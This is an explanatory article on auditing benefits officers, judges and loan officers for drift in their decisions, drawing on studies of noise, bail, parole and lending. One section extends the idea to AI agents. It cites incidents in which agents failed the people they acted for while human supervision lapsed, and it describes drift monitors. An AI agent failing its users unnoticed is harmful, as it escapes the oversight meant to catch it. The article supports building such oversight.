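# Using AI to audit human decision-makers for drift, and whether the same audit works on AI agents

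## What it means to audit decision-makers for drift

In a drift audit, an organisation uses software to check its staff's past decisions and find people or offices whose way of deciding has moved away from a standard. Banks can audit loan officers this way, and employers can audit recruiters. Suppose an officer in a benefits office decides about 800 disability claims a year, and her approval rate rises from 52 percent in the first quarter to 57, 61 and then 66 percent in the last. No single approval looks odd, and her supervisor, who reads a few of her files each month, has no complaint. A program that processes every decision in the office's database finds that her latest quarter differs from her earlier ones by more than her usual variation, and flags her for a senior colleague to review.

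So far the program has shown only that the officer's approval rate rose. An approval rate can rise for very different reasons, and most of them don't call for speaking to the officer.

### Drift and the things that look like it

Drift is a lasting change in how a decision-maker treats similar cases that no change in the rules or the cases explains. The officer used to want two medical reports for a back injury, say, and now accepts one. The change need not be for the worse, since she may have been too strict a year ago. Four other things can produce similar numbers:

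- Noise is unwanted scatter in decisions on similar cases, whether between people or within one person. The officer approves a claim on Monday and refuses its near twin on Thursday, with no trend either way.
- Bias is a constant lean. She has approved about ten claims in a hundred too many since her first week, and still does.
- The rules can change. The legislature lowers the bar for disability, and she applies the new bar correctly.
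- The case mix can change, meaning the make-up of the cases a decision-maker receives. The office starts sending her claims from a district with a good hospital, and those files hold more medical evidence.

Roughly, then:

*approval rate = what the rules and the case mix would produce + constant bias + drift + noise*

This is a simplification, since an officer may be lenient only about back pain. But it is enough to show the difficulty, which is that the office observes only the left-hand side.

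A change in the rules can outweigh every other influence on decisions. Examiners who heard disability benefit appeals at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) found for the claimant in 15.2 percent of decisions in fiscal 1960 and in 41.6 percent by 1970. Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, name two legal changes that may have contributed. A 1960 court ruling led the agency to seek more evidence from vocational experts, and a 1965 amendment replaced the requirement that a disability be of "long-continued and indefinite duration" with a requirement that it be expected to last at least 12 months. An audit that compared the two years without accounting for these legal changes could have flagged examiners across the country for following the law.

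*An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) uses "decision drift" more broadly, for changes to decisions in general, including deliberate edits to the rules. The paper is about software that reconstructs decision rules from business process logs. Its definition suits an analyst who wants an up-to-date model of a process, but it is too broad for an audit of people.

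Case mix and bias are harder to separate, as more recent figures from the same agency illustrate. Administrative law judges now hear these appeals. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers the 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal 2023. Their allowance rates averaged 57 percent and ranged from 6 to 95 percent. In one hearing office, one judge's rate was 91 percent and another's was 21 percent. These differences are not evidence of drift, because figures from a single year cannot show whether any judge has changed.

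Differences in the cases judges hear probably explain part of the spread. Of the 27 employees whom the inspectors interviewed, nine cited claimants' access to health care, which brings fuller medical records, and seven cited local demographics, such as heavy industry with physical injuries that are easier to prove. But these differences cannot explain the whole spread. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated how judges would treat a typical claim, one with average values on every other factor in its analysis. The estimated chance of approval still ranged from 37 to 82 percent depending on the judge, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

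An unusual rate also doesn't prove that the decisions are wrong. The inspectors looked at the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest. For most of these 24, the Appeals Council, the SSA's internal appeal body, agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed. But it had reviewed from 2 to 159 decisions per judge, so for some of them its agreement is weak evidence that their decisions were sound.

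### The audit, step by step

An audit for drift has six steps.

1. Record. The organisation stores each decision as structured data: who decided, when, with what result, and the facts of the case that bear on it. Scanned letters are of little use.
2. Choose a reference standard, meaning what to compare a decision with. It can be the person's own past, colleagues, the written rule, or the later outcome.
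3. Test for change. Software calculates whether recent decisions differ from the reference standard by more than chance and case mix would produce.
4. Flag. If the difference passes a threshold that managers fixed beforehand, the software issues a flag, a signal that a decision or a decision-maker departs from the reference standard.
5. Review. A person reads a selection of the files behind the flag and judges whether there was drift or a false alarm, a flag where no drift occurred.
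6. Act. Managers may retrain the officer, clarify a rule that several people misread, correct the reference standard, or leave things alone.

Review is especially important because drift can be rare. *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, a study of a practical clinical examination, looked for examiners who marked more harshly over time and found the pattern in one of 228 opportunities. At that rate, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of steady examiners would raise about eleven false alarms for the one real case. A reviewer who accepts every flag without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias, would pass all eleven on to management as findings.

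A drift audit examines decisions that people have already made. This distinguishes it from the software benefits agencies use to flag suspected fraud, which examines claimants rather than officers, and from the scoring tools that advise lenders and recruiters before they decide. Scoring tools can still interfere with a drift audit. If an officer sees a risk score before she decides, an update to the tool may change her approval rate even though her own habits are the same. The record of each decision should therefore include which version of the tool produced the score she saw.

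### The noise audit

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein described the noise audit, which closely resembles the drift audit, in their book *Noise* (2021). An organisation gives the same realistic case to staff who do interchangeable work and has each of them answer with a precise number, such as a premium in dollars. It then measures how far apart the answers are. Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that nobody has to know the correct answer, because if the judgments vary, the errors vary too.

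In an example on Collins's blog, one person sets a price of $200 and another sets $400. The $200 difference is divided by their $300 average, which makes the noise about 66 percent. Averaging over all possible pairs gives the score for that case. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, describes such an audit that two of the book's authors ran at an insurance company. The median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43 percent between claims adjusters. If one underwriter quotes a customer $200 and another quotes the same customer $350, their quotes differ by roughly 55 percent. The authors also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they would expect in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10 percent.

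Kahneman cares about scatter because of a statistical identity: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose a claimant's true remaining capacity for work is 50 percent, and three assessors put it at 60, 70 and 80. Their average error is 20 points, so bias contributes 400. Their scatter around their average of 70 contributes about 67, and the two add up to the mean of the three squared errors, about 467. Here "bias" means the average error of the whole group. The book counts one judge's consistent severity as a form of noise, "level noise", because it is a difference between people, but an audit of individuals counts it as that judge's bias.

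Disability assessments are also noisy. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, analysed two Swiss studies in which four psychiatrists rated each of 55 claimants, one as interviewer and three from video. Even when psychiatrists gave the same overall rating of functional limitations, their estimates of remaining work capacity ranged from 5 to 100 percent. More intensive training before the second study improved agreement by about 20 percent, which the researchers considered far from enough. They also cite an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists received identical information about one hypothetical claimant. Eight found no impairment, ten found partial impairment, and four found no capacity for work.

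A noise audit cannot detect drift because it measures a single moment, and if a whole office grows lenient together, the spread between colleagues stays the same. To find drift, the organisation has to give its staff the same cases again later. Testing bodies already do this with exam answers. In the routine described by Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, scorers re-mark a selection of old answers on a later occasion, and analysts compare the new marks with the old. The cases in a fixed set like this, with agreed answers or recorded earlier decisions, are called anchor cases.

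One changed answer is weak evidence of drift. Kahneman and Sibony pointed out in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that people who meet the same problem twice without recognising it can answer differently, which is noise within one person. The choice of old cases also affects the result. Donoghue and Sgammato constructed examples in which the usual test indicated no drift, more lenient scoring or stricter scoring, depending only on how the analysts had selected the answers for rescoring.

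An audit of ordinary records needs no staged cases and takes none of the staff's time. But no two officers have decided the same claim, so differences between their decisions can reflect case mix. A noise audit avoids this problem by giving every officer the same cases.

### Why appeals and spot checks leave a gap

Most organisations that might want such an audit already hear appeals and review a sample of decisions. But almost all appeals are against unfavourable decisions. Ray and Lubbers note that the Appeals Council receives few appeals against favourable decisions, and that in those few, the person appealing usually accepts the award and disputes which impairment justified it. An officer who drifts towards leniency will therefore tend to generate fewer appeals. One who drifts towards strictness will generate more, but they arrive as separate cases, and a reviewer who corrects one may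 never see the rest.

Correcting cases one by one also seems to have taught the SSA's judges little. The most common reasons for sending a decision back stayed much the same over the years, and reports from small random samples did not noticeably improve quality either. This is largely an insider's observation, since Ray sat on the Appeals Council and helped build the data system that the article praises, but the number of cases sampled per judge supports him. From 2010 the agency randomly sampled between 3,500 and 7,100 decisions a year, enough for valid statistics on a region. Spread evenly over the 1,251 judges of fiscal 2023, even 7,100 decisions would come to fewer than six each. An allowance rate based on six cases has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the roughly 300 cases that the average judge closed that year.

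The argument for software is mostly about coverage. A program can process every approval and refusal, and the SSA eventually built a system that searches its records for anomalies in this way. But a program has access only to the fields in the database, so one that counts awards cannot detect that the medical evidence does not support an award, as a lawyer reading the file could. It therefore makes sense to use a machine audit to direct human reviewers to where they are most likely to find problems. Agencies need to test whether an audit does this, and they do not always do so. GAO found that the SSA was running five kinds of quality review on its judges' decisions, some with overlapping aims, and had not evaluated how well any of them worked.

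### From officials to AI agents

Organisations now delegate some of their work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task through a series of their own decisions and actions, such as calls to software tools. An agent that sorts benefit claims leaves a record of finished decisions, much as an officer does, so the same audit might work on it.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for such audits. It examines 695 documented incidents in which AI agents failed the people using or encountering them. What those people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. In some high-autonomy incidents, supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. A supervisor who has stopped looking is in much the same position as one who reads a few files a month.

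Parts of this audit design already appear in work on AI systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes monitors that record an agent's behaviour as a stream, compare recent stretches with a baseline, and flag significant deviation. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes repeatedly giving an AI system the same test questions, which would serve as anchor cases. According to Donoghue and Sgammato, comparing successive versions of an automated scoring engine raises the same issues as comparing human scorers on two occasions.

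It is less clear how much agents drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that behavioural degradation could affect nearly half of long-running agents and cut their task success by 42 percent, but these figures come from simulation and do not establish how often agents drift in actual use. Agents' success rates also vary substantially across repeated trials of the same task, so one strange run is no better evidence of drift than one strange approval by the benefits officer. The definition of drift also assumes that the same decision-maker is there before and after the change. If a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the change may be closer to replacing the officer than to drift in the officer's decisions.

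## Choosing what each decision is compared with

Whether the benefits officer in the first example has drifted depends on what the audit compares her with. Her approval rate rose from 52 to 66 percent in a year, so she has moved away from her own past decisions. If her colleagues approve 65 percent of similar claims, she has also moved towards them. If the written rule has always required only one medical report for a back injury, she has begun to follow it. And if the claimants she used to refuse turned out to be unable to work, she was probably wrong to refuse them and right to approve similar claims now. All of these can be true at once, so managers have to decide which comparison they care about before the software flags anything.

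### A person's own past decisions

The simplest method compares an officer's approval rate this quarter with last year's. It misses changes that cancel out, as when she becomes stricter about back pain and more lenient about depression. A better method is to fit a statistical model to her earlier decisions, so that it can predict what she would have decided from the recorded facts of a case. The software then applies the model to her new cases and counts how often her decisions differ from the predictions, and in which direction.

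Such a model can be more accurate than the person it imitates. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced the ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86 percent of the psychologists, the model predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist did, though not by much. The typical model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's ratings.

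The model does better because it is consistent, while the noise in a psychologist's own ratings only lowers accuracy. But the model also loses something, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce a sound judgement about how particular scores combine. Goldberg expressed the balance in a formula:

*gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)*

Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores. Rs is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the psychologist's own model. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it reflects any insight the psychologist has beyond a weighted sum. On average, Re was 0.46, Rs 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The model's consistency therefore adds about 0.07 and losing that insight subtracts a little under 0.05, which leaves a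 gain of just under 0.03.

Later studies mostly found the same. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined results from 52 judgement tasks and found that the model beat the person in 42. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, but only 0.03 for experts. For loan officers, the gain was between 0.02 and 0.09. In a task close to hiring, where managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed, the model's correlation was 0.08 lower than the managers'.

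So for an audit, a model of the officer's past decisions usually represents her standard more fairly than a handful of her old files, because it averages out her off days. It doesn't need many cases either. When Goldberg built the models on only 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, they beat the psychologists in 72 percent of comparisons. But a model also copies a person's habitual mistakes. An officer who has been too lenient about back pain since her first week will match her own model closely, so the audit won't flag her.

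Unlike Goldberg's psychologists, officials often have information that their models lack. Paul Meehl, who had collected Goldberg's data, described this problem in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula predicts very reliably that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Similarly, an officer who approves a claim that her model would refuse may have noticed that the claimant could not hold a pen, and the database may have no field for that.

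*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether people use such unrecorded knowledge. The researchers applied it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients who were nearly identical on the nine inputs to a standard risk score, then randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs, repeating this many times across the whole set. If the doctors had used nothing beyond those nine inputs, the swapped decisions would have matched what the patients turned out to need about as well as the real ones did. The real decisions matched better, so the doctors were using other information. The risk score was arguably still more accurate overall, so people can use relevant information that a model lacks and still make worse decisions.

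*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. That algorithm predicted defendants' behaviour, whereas an own-past model predicts the judge's, but reviewers can draw a similar lesson. A departure from the model is a reason to read the file and to check any claim that the decision-maker had information the model lacked.

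The own-past standard compares a person's decisions with their earlier ones, so it is the natural choice when managers want to know whether someone has changed. It suits people with a long record in one job but is useless for new recruits. It also needs a fixed starting period, because if the baseline keeps moving forward, slow drift can become part of it and go undetected.

### Colleagues' decisions

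Comparing an officer with colleagues who handle similar cases can reveal a constant bias, which comparing her with her own past cannot. The colleagues' average may also be a rough guide to the right answer. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the result correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. Averaging cancels the errors that people make separately, but not the errors they share.

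How far a person's decisions are from the average is a poor guide to their quality. In Goldberg's data, models of psychologists who rated much as the group did were about as accurate as the group average. Models of the psychologists who differed most from the group were either much more accurate or much less accurate. The officer flagged as an outlier may therefore be the best in the office, and a manager who simply pulls outliers back to the average could make decisions worse.

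The colleague standard is still the right one when the worry is equal treatment, meaning that two claimants with the same injury should not get different answers because different officers handled their claims. It works best where the office assigns cases at random, so that the officers' cases are comparable.

### Self and colleagues compared: the Harris County magistrates

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared magistrates both with themselves and with their colleagues, using bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates there hold hearings for people arrested for more serious misdemeanours, such as domestic violence or repeat drunk driving. A magistrate can release the defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court with no payment in advance, or demand a secured bond, which the defendant must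 pay for. The data covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, in which 21 magistrates refused a personal bond 82.5 percent of the time.

The researchers modelled each magistrate with decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25, that ends in a prediction. Many trees can fit a magistrate's decisions about equally well, so the researchers collected every tree that scored within 1 percent of the best one. If none of these trees predicted the magistrate's actual decision in a case, the researchers called the case unexplainable. About 18 percent of all cases were unexplainable, with a range of 2 to 33 percent across magistrates.

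They then read the paperwork for 100 unexplainable cases and traced every one to an error or a gap in the data. Some cases had form errors, such as ticked boxes for both kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or time in custody outside the county. In the rest, the magistrate relied on details that the database doesn't hold, such as how violent an incident was. For example, of two men facing the same charge of family assault, the one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while the one who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child did not.

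Apart from the form errors, these are Meehl's broken-leg cases. An audit that relied on the county's database would have flagged all of them, and on this evidence nearly every flag would have been a false alarm. But the evidence comes from the magistrates' own written reasons, and a magistrate who decides on a whim can still write down a plausible detail.

Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplainable cases, which the good trees had got wrong, and then fitted one small tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. The trees matched between 75 and 100 percent of these decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Removing the unexplainable cases makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are. On the full data, the best tree for each magistrate matched between about 60 and 99 percent of decisions.

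To measure consistency, the paper matches a case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a colleague. Similar cases were treated alike about 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did. The 76 percent is the paper's headline number, and its charts put most magistrates between 60 and 80 percent.

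The researchers treat 50 percent as the level of random guessing, which is too low when refusals are so common. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). So 76 percent is only 5 points better than chance, and 55 percent is worse than chance. This may be because the researchers drew about 1,000 comparisons for every pair of magistrates, so a magistrate with few cases and an unusual refusal rate counted as much as a busy one.

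The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because both come from the same set of comparisons. Part of the gap may only reflect general severity, since a magistrate who refuses nearly everyone will nearly always decide similar cases the same way. But the trees also differed, and those fitted to one magistrate were wrong in about 6 percent of that magistrate's own cases and far more often in the cases of two colleagues. Differences in case mix may have contributed, because a program could guess from the facts of a case which magistrate had heard it 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent by chance.

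These results favour the own-past standard for an audit of drift. The magistrates were more consistent with themselves than with each other, so a comparison with colleagues would flag long-standing differences from the first day, and reviewers would struggle to spot a real change among them. The colleague standard is better for finding out whether a defendant's freedom depends on who is on duty and where. For one pair of magistrates, the trees' outputs differed in 94 percent of cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger, which suggests that the county could start with clearer guidance on age.

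Comparing decision-makers with their own past decisions does not suit everyone. A decision tree matched one magistrate's decisions only 77 percent of the time, even after the researchers had removed the unexplainable cases and let the tree grow too complex. For someone like that, anchor cases would be a more reliable test than a model. The study pooled five years of decisions and did not look for drift, so a magistrate who began deciding differently in 2022 would appear inconsistent. To detect drift, an audit would have to fit its trees to the early years and test them on the later ones.

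How far these findings apply beyond courts depends largely on how much of the information behind a decision is recorded in the database. Consumer credit is probably the closest match, since a loan application consists mostly of figures that the lender stores. In disability benefits, much of the evidence is in medical reports, so the share of unexplainable cases could well be higher than 18 percent. Hiring is even less similar to courts, because a recruiter makes fewer decisions and learns a good deal in interviews. The managers beat their own model at picking salesmen, which is consistent with this, but a single task is weak evidence. The exact percentages probably don't apply outside courts, but the general pattern of wide differences between colleagues probably does, given what noise audits have found among insurance underwriters and disability assessors.

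### The written rule

Comparing decisions with a written rule can expose drift that everyone in an office shares, because the rule stays the same when the office's habits change. A comparison with colleagues misses this drift. Using a written rule also lets the software account for legal changes, provided that the organisation records which version of the rule applied on the day of each decision.

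How well this works depends on the kind of rule, and Harris County has had several. Until a court settlement in 2019, it used a bail schedule that started at $500 for a misdemeanour and rose in $500 steps depending on the charge and the defendant's record. A program could have recalculated every amount and listed the exceptions. A program can also check the settlement's rule that most people arrested for misdemeanours must go free promptly without a hearing. But for the more serious categories, a magistrate who wants a secured bond must find "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public. A program can't determine from a database whether the evidence was convincing. It can only check whether the magistrate followed the required procedure, for instance by recording reasons, which the settlement also requires.

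Lawyers call a fixed requirement a rule and an open-ended one a standard, and most policies mix the two. A benefits agency may have a fixed income limit and a vague test of capacity for work. A lender may cap repayments at a share of income and let the loan officer judge "character". It is sensible to audit the fixed parts against the policy's text and use another comparison for the rest. Some agencies have drawn up decision trees of their own policies, as the section on benefits describes.

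Compliance also doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. Under the old schedule, magistrates kept to the listed amounts in the vast majority of cases, in hearings that typically lasted a minute or two, so an audit against that schedule would have found almost no drift. Yet most defendants could not pay, and the county ended up in federal court.

### Later outcomes

An audit can compare decisions with their outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid or the new employee stayed. Outcomes can show that a whole office is wrong, and even that its written rule is wrong, but organisations see them for only some of their decisions. This is called the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017.

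Suppose a loan officer receives 100 applications a month and approves 60, of which 6 default, a rate of 10 percent. She then becomes stricter and approves only the safest 40, of which 2 default. Her default rate has halved, and an audit based on repayment would record an improvement. But of the 20 riskier applicants she used to approve each month, 4 defaulted and 16 repaid. The bank is now turning away 16 good borrowers a month, and the audit misses this because rejected applicants have no repayment records.

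If she had become more lenient, the audit would have worked. Suppose she approves 80, and 7 of the extra 20 default. Her default rate rises to 16 percent, and the bank finds out, though perhaps a year or two late. In lending and hiring, then, outcomes are more likely to reveal drift towards leniency than drift towards strictness.

Researchers have tried to fill in the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method rests on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from the experts' own decisions in cases where they are very confident, and from real outcomes elsewhere. This is a reasonable compromise, but it has the same weakness as the colleague standard, because a mistake that all the experts share is treated as correct.

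Another approach uses the fact that some courts assign cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. The review *Man and machine* (2026) explains that researchers have used this to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, is more cautious and calculates how bad these missing outcomes could possibly be instead of estimating them.

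The method is easiest to follow with loans. Suppose a bank assigns applications to officers at random, and consider only applicants with steady jobs.

1. A lenient officer approves 90 out of 100, and 9 of them default. Even if all 10 refused applicants would have defaulted, the total for 100 such applicants could not exceed 19.
2. A strict officer receives 100 applicants of the same kind, approves 60, and sees 5 default. At most 19 of his 100 would default, so at most 14 of the 40 he refused would have done so, or 35 percent.
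3. The strict officer also lends to applicants with irregular incomes, and 45 percent of those loans go bad.

He is refusing people whose default rate is at most 35 percent while lending to people whose rate is 45 percent. Private knowledge cannot justify this. If he used everything he knew, predicted accurately, and approved everyone below some cutoff for risk, the default rate would be no higher than the cutoff in any group he approved and no lower in any group he refused. His cutoff would have to be both at least 45 percent and at most 35 percent, which is impossible. The test therefore allows for any kind of private knowledge, which a simple comparison with a model does not.

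Rambachan's method needs an assumption about motives. If the bank wants to support the self-employed and the officer knowingly accepts more risk from them, he is applying a different risk limit to each group and has made no mistake. Rambachan therefore has to specify which characteristics may affect a decision-maker's preferences and which matter only as signs of risk. Someone who allows every characteristic to affect preferences can explain away almost any pattern of decisions.

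In a working paper, Rambachan (2022) applied the test to bail judges in New York City and estimated that at least 20 percent of them make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. He tested whether the 25 busiest judges from 2008 to 2013, each with at least 5,000 cases, misjudged who would fail to appear in court. About half failed the test before he corrected for running it many times, and 20 to 32 percent failed afterwards, depending on which characteristics he allowed to affect their preferences. The judges distinguished too little between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants.

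These mistakes need not be drift, because a judge who had misread risk in the same way since the first day would also fail the test. To find drift, an auditor would have to run the test on successive periods, and few people decide enough cases for that. At 800 claims a year, the benefits officer would need more than six years to decide 5,000.

Rambachan lists hiring, loan approvals and disability insurance as decisions of the same kind, but his method applies to them only where cases reach decision-makers more or less at random. Many lenders and employers send cases to whichever branch or team handles them, though they could randomise a share. Disability insurance has a further problem, because an award can change the outcome. Someone who receives a benefit has less reason to look for work, so later unemployment does not prove the claim was sound. Outcomes are therefore most useful in lending,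 as an occasional check on whether the bank's rule or its officers' shared habits are any good. They arrive too late, and for too few cases, to support quarterly flags on individual officers.

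## Separating a real change from chance and from a change in cases

Luck or a change in cases can move an officer's figures away from any reference standard, even when the way she decides hasn't changed. Luck is easier to allow for because its usual size can be estimated from the number of claims. How well managers can allow for a change in cases depends on what the agency has recorded about each case.

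Suppose an agency employs 1,000 officers. Each decides 200 claims a month and normally approves 40 percent of them, which is 80 claims.

### Adjusting for the cases

Suppose also that the agency's officers approve 70 percent of claims with strong medical evidence and 30 percent of claims with weak evidence. In a normal month, an officer gets 50 strong claims and 150 weak ones, so she approves about 35 + 45 = 80.

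Officer A begins to receive claims from a district with a good hospital. She now gets 80 strong claims and 120 weak ones, and approves 56 of the strong claims and 36 of the weak ones, for a total of 92, or 46 percent. Officer B gets the same mix of claims as before, but she has become more lenient and also approves 92. The two officers look identical on a chart of raw approval rates.

Case-mix adjustment separates them. An analyst fits a statistical model to decisions from a fixed earlier period, and the model gives each new claim a probability of approval based on its recorded facts. The sum of these probabilities is the number of approvals to expect:

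*E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ*

*adjusted difference = O − E*

Here pᵢ is the probability that claim i would have been approved under the earlier standard, n is the number of claims, and O is the observed number of approvals. For Officer A, the difference is 92 − 92 = 0. For Officer B, it is 92 − 80 = 12 claims, or 6 percentage points.

Hospital statisticians have long made the same correction, because a hospital with many elderly patients will probably have a higher death rate than one serving younger people. This is one reason *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to comparing hospitals, warns against ranking them in simple league tables.

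A model can adjust only for facts that somebody recorded. If Officer B's new claims included more people who visibly could not hold a pen, her 12 extra approvals might be correct. The agency can largely solve this problem by assigning claims at random, because every officer then gets about the same share of such claimants, whether or not anyone records their difficulty. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, which the statistics below allow for.

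But random assignment doesn't keep the mix constant over time, since a recession or a new clinic can change the whole pool of claims. A fair audit therefore compares an officer's change with the change among colleagues who draw from the same pool. If Officer B's rate rises by 6 points while the colleagues' rate stays at 40 percent, a change in the cases is unlikely to be the reason. If everyone's rate rises by 6 points together, random assignment can't show whether the claims changed or the whole office drifted.

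Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, show how much adjustment can matter when assignment is not random. They analysed 96,318 arraignments (the first court hearings after an arrest) before 41 judges in a large American city. The share of defendants released without conditions fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning. Judges becoming harsher as they tire could produce this drop, but so could other changes during the day. The court heard people roughly in the order of their arrest, and the mix of charges, courtrooms and defence lawyers changed as the day went on.

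The researchers adjusted for this with two models. One predicted the time of a hearing from the facts of the case, and the other predicted release from those facts and the time. The combined estimate is reliable if either model is correct, provided that the data include every relevant fact that varies with the time of day. After adjustment, the release rate fell by only about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and it didn't fall at all in the afternoon. (The adjusted figures for the very start of the day rest on too few cases to be precise.)

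Even the 6 points could partly reflect something unrecorded, such as the defendants' manners. Shroff and Vamvourellis had a better comparison for the effect of lunch, because whether a case comes up just before or just after the break is nearly a matter of chance. They could compare raw release rates in the half hours on either side without a model. The rate rose by 0.5 points after the break, with a margin of error from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise, so a rest and a meal made little or no difference.

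### The dispute over the parole study

That result will surprise anyone who has heard of the "hungry judge". The idea comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent to nearly zero, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing.

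This reading holds only if prisoners heard late in a session had cases as good as those heard early. Danziger and colleagues gave three reasons to think they did. The order of cases depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, judges knew nothing about the next case when they chose to take a break, and the pattern remained after controlling for the severity of the crime, earlier imprisonment and other facts in the file.

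Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that they typically heard prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway. The original authors replied that the pattern held after they controlled for lawyers, but they didn't report how much smaller it became. Their evidence that prisons did not determine the order covered only five of the 50 days.

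Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that scheduling could also produce the pattern, even with cases in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires but won't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the cases that would be refused could still be finished in time, compared with 12 percent of those that would be approved. The last cases before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the postponed approvals come up first in the next session. The simulated approval rate fell about as steeply as the real one.

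A judge would need some hint of a case's length to do this, such as the thickness of the file. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the fall disappeared. A smaller fall of roughly 15 percent returned when he dropped the last 5 percent of cases from each session, as in the original study's graph, and made successive rulings slightly similar.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, analysed newly collected data on 804 rulings from the same parole system in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The parole rate fell from about 60 percent to around 30 over a session. Of the 12 case characteristics they checked, 11 were evenly spread across a session. The exception was whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Prisoners in the first three places were 17 points more likely to have one, and having one went with an 18-point higher chance of parole.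 Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 3 points between the first three places and the rest, so lawyers probably explain only a small part of the fall. Late cases took about as long as early ones, which counts against Glöckner's explanation. The effect shrank but persisted when the researchers left out the last three cases.

Most likely, order had some effect on these boards and the original figures greatly exaggerated it. A drop from 65 percent to almost nothing is hard to attribute to tiredness. Glöckner estimates the drop at nearly two standard deviations, whereas a test of mental fatigue in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Studies elsewhere have found small, inconsistent effects. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found fewer dismissals late in arraignment sessions at an Arkansas traffic court, but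 no such pattern in trials.

An audit of benefits officers could easily make the same mistake. If approvals take longer to write up than denials, an officer who leaves time-consuming claims until after the end of the quarter will appear to have become stricter. The agency therefore needs to record not only each decision but also when the claim arrived, who chose the order in which claims were handled, and which claims were put off.

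### Control charts

Suppose the adjustment is sound and Officer B's rate really is higher than her cases would predict. It could still be luck. The standard error measures how far a monthly rate typically strays from its long-run level by chance:

*SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

Here p is the normal approval rate as a fraction, and n is the number of claims in the month. For the officers in the example, √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.0346, or about 3.5 percentage points.

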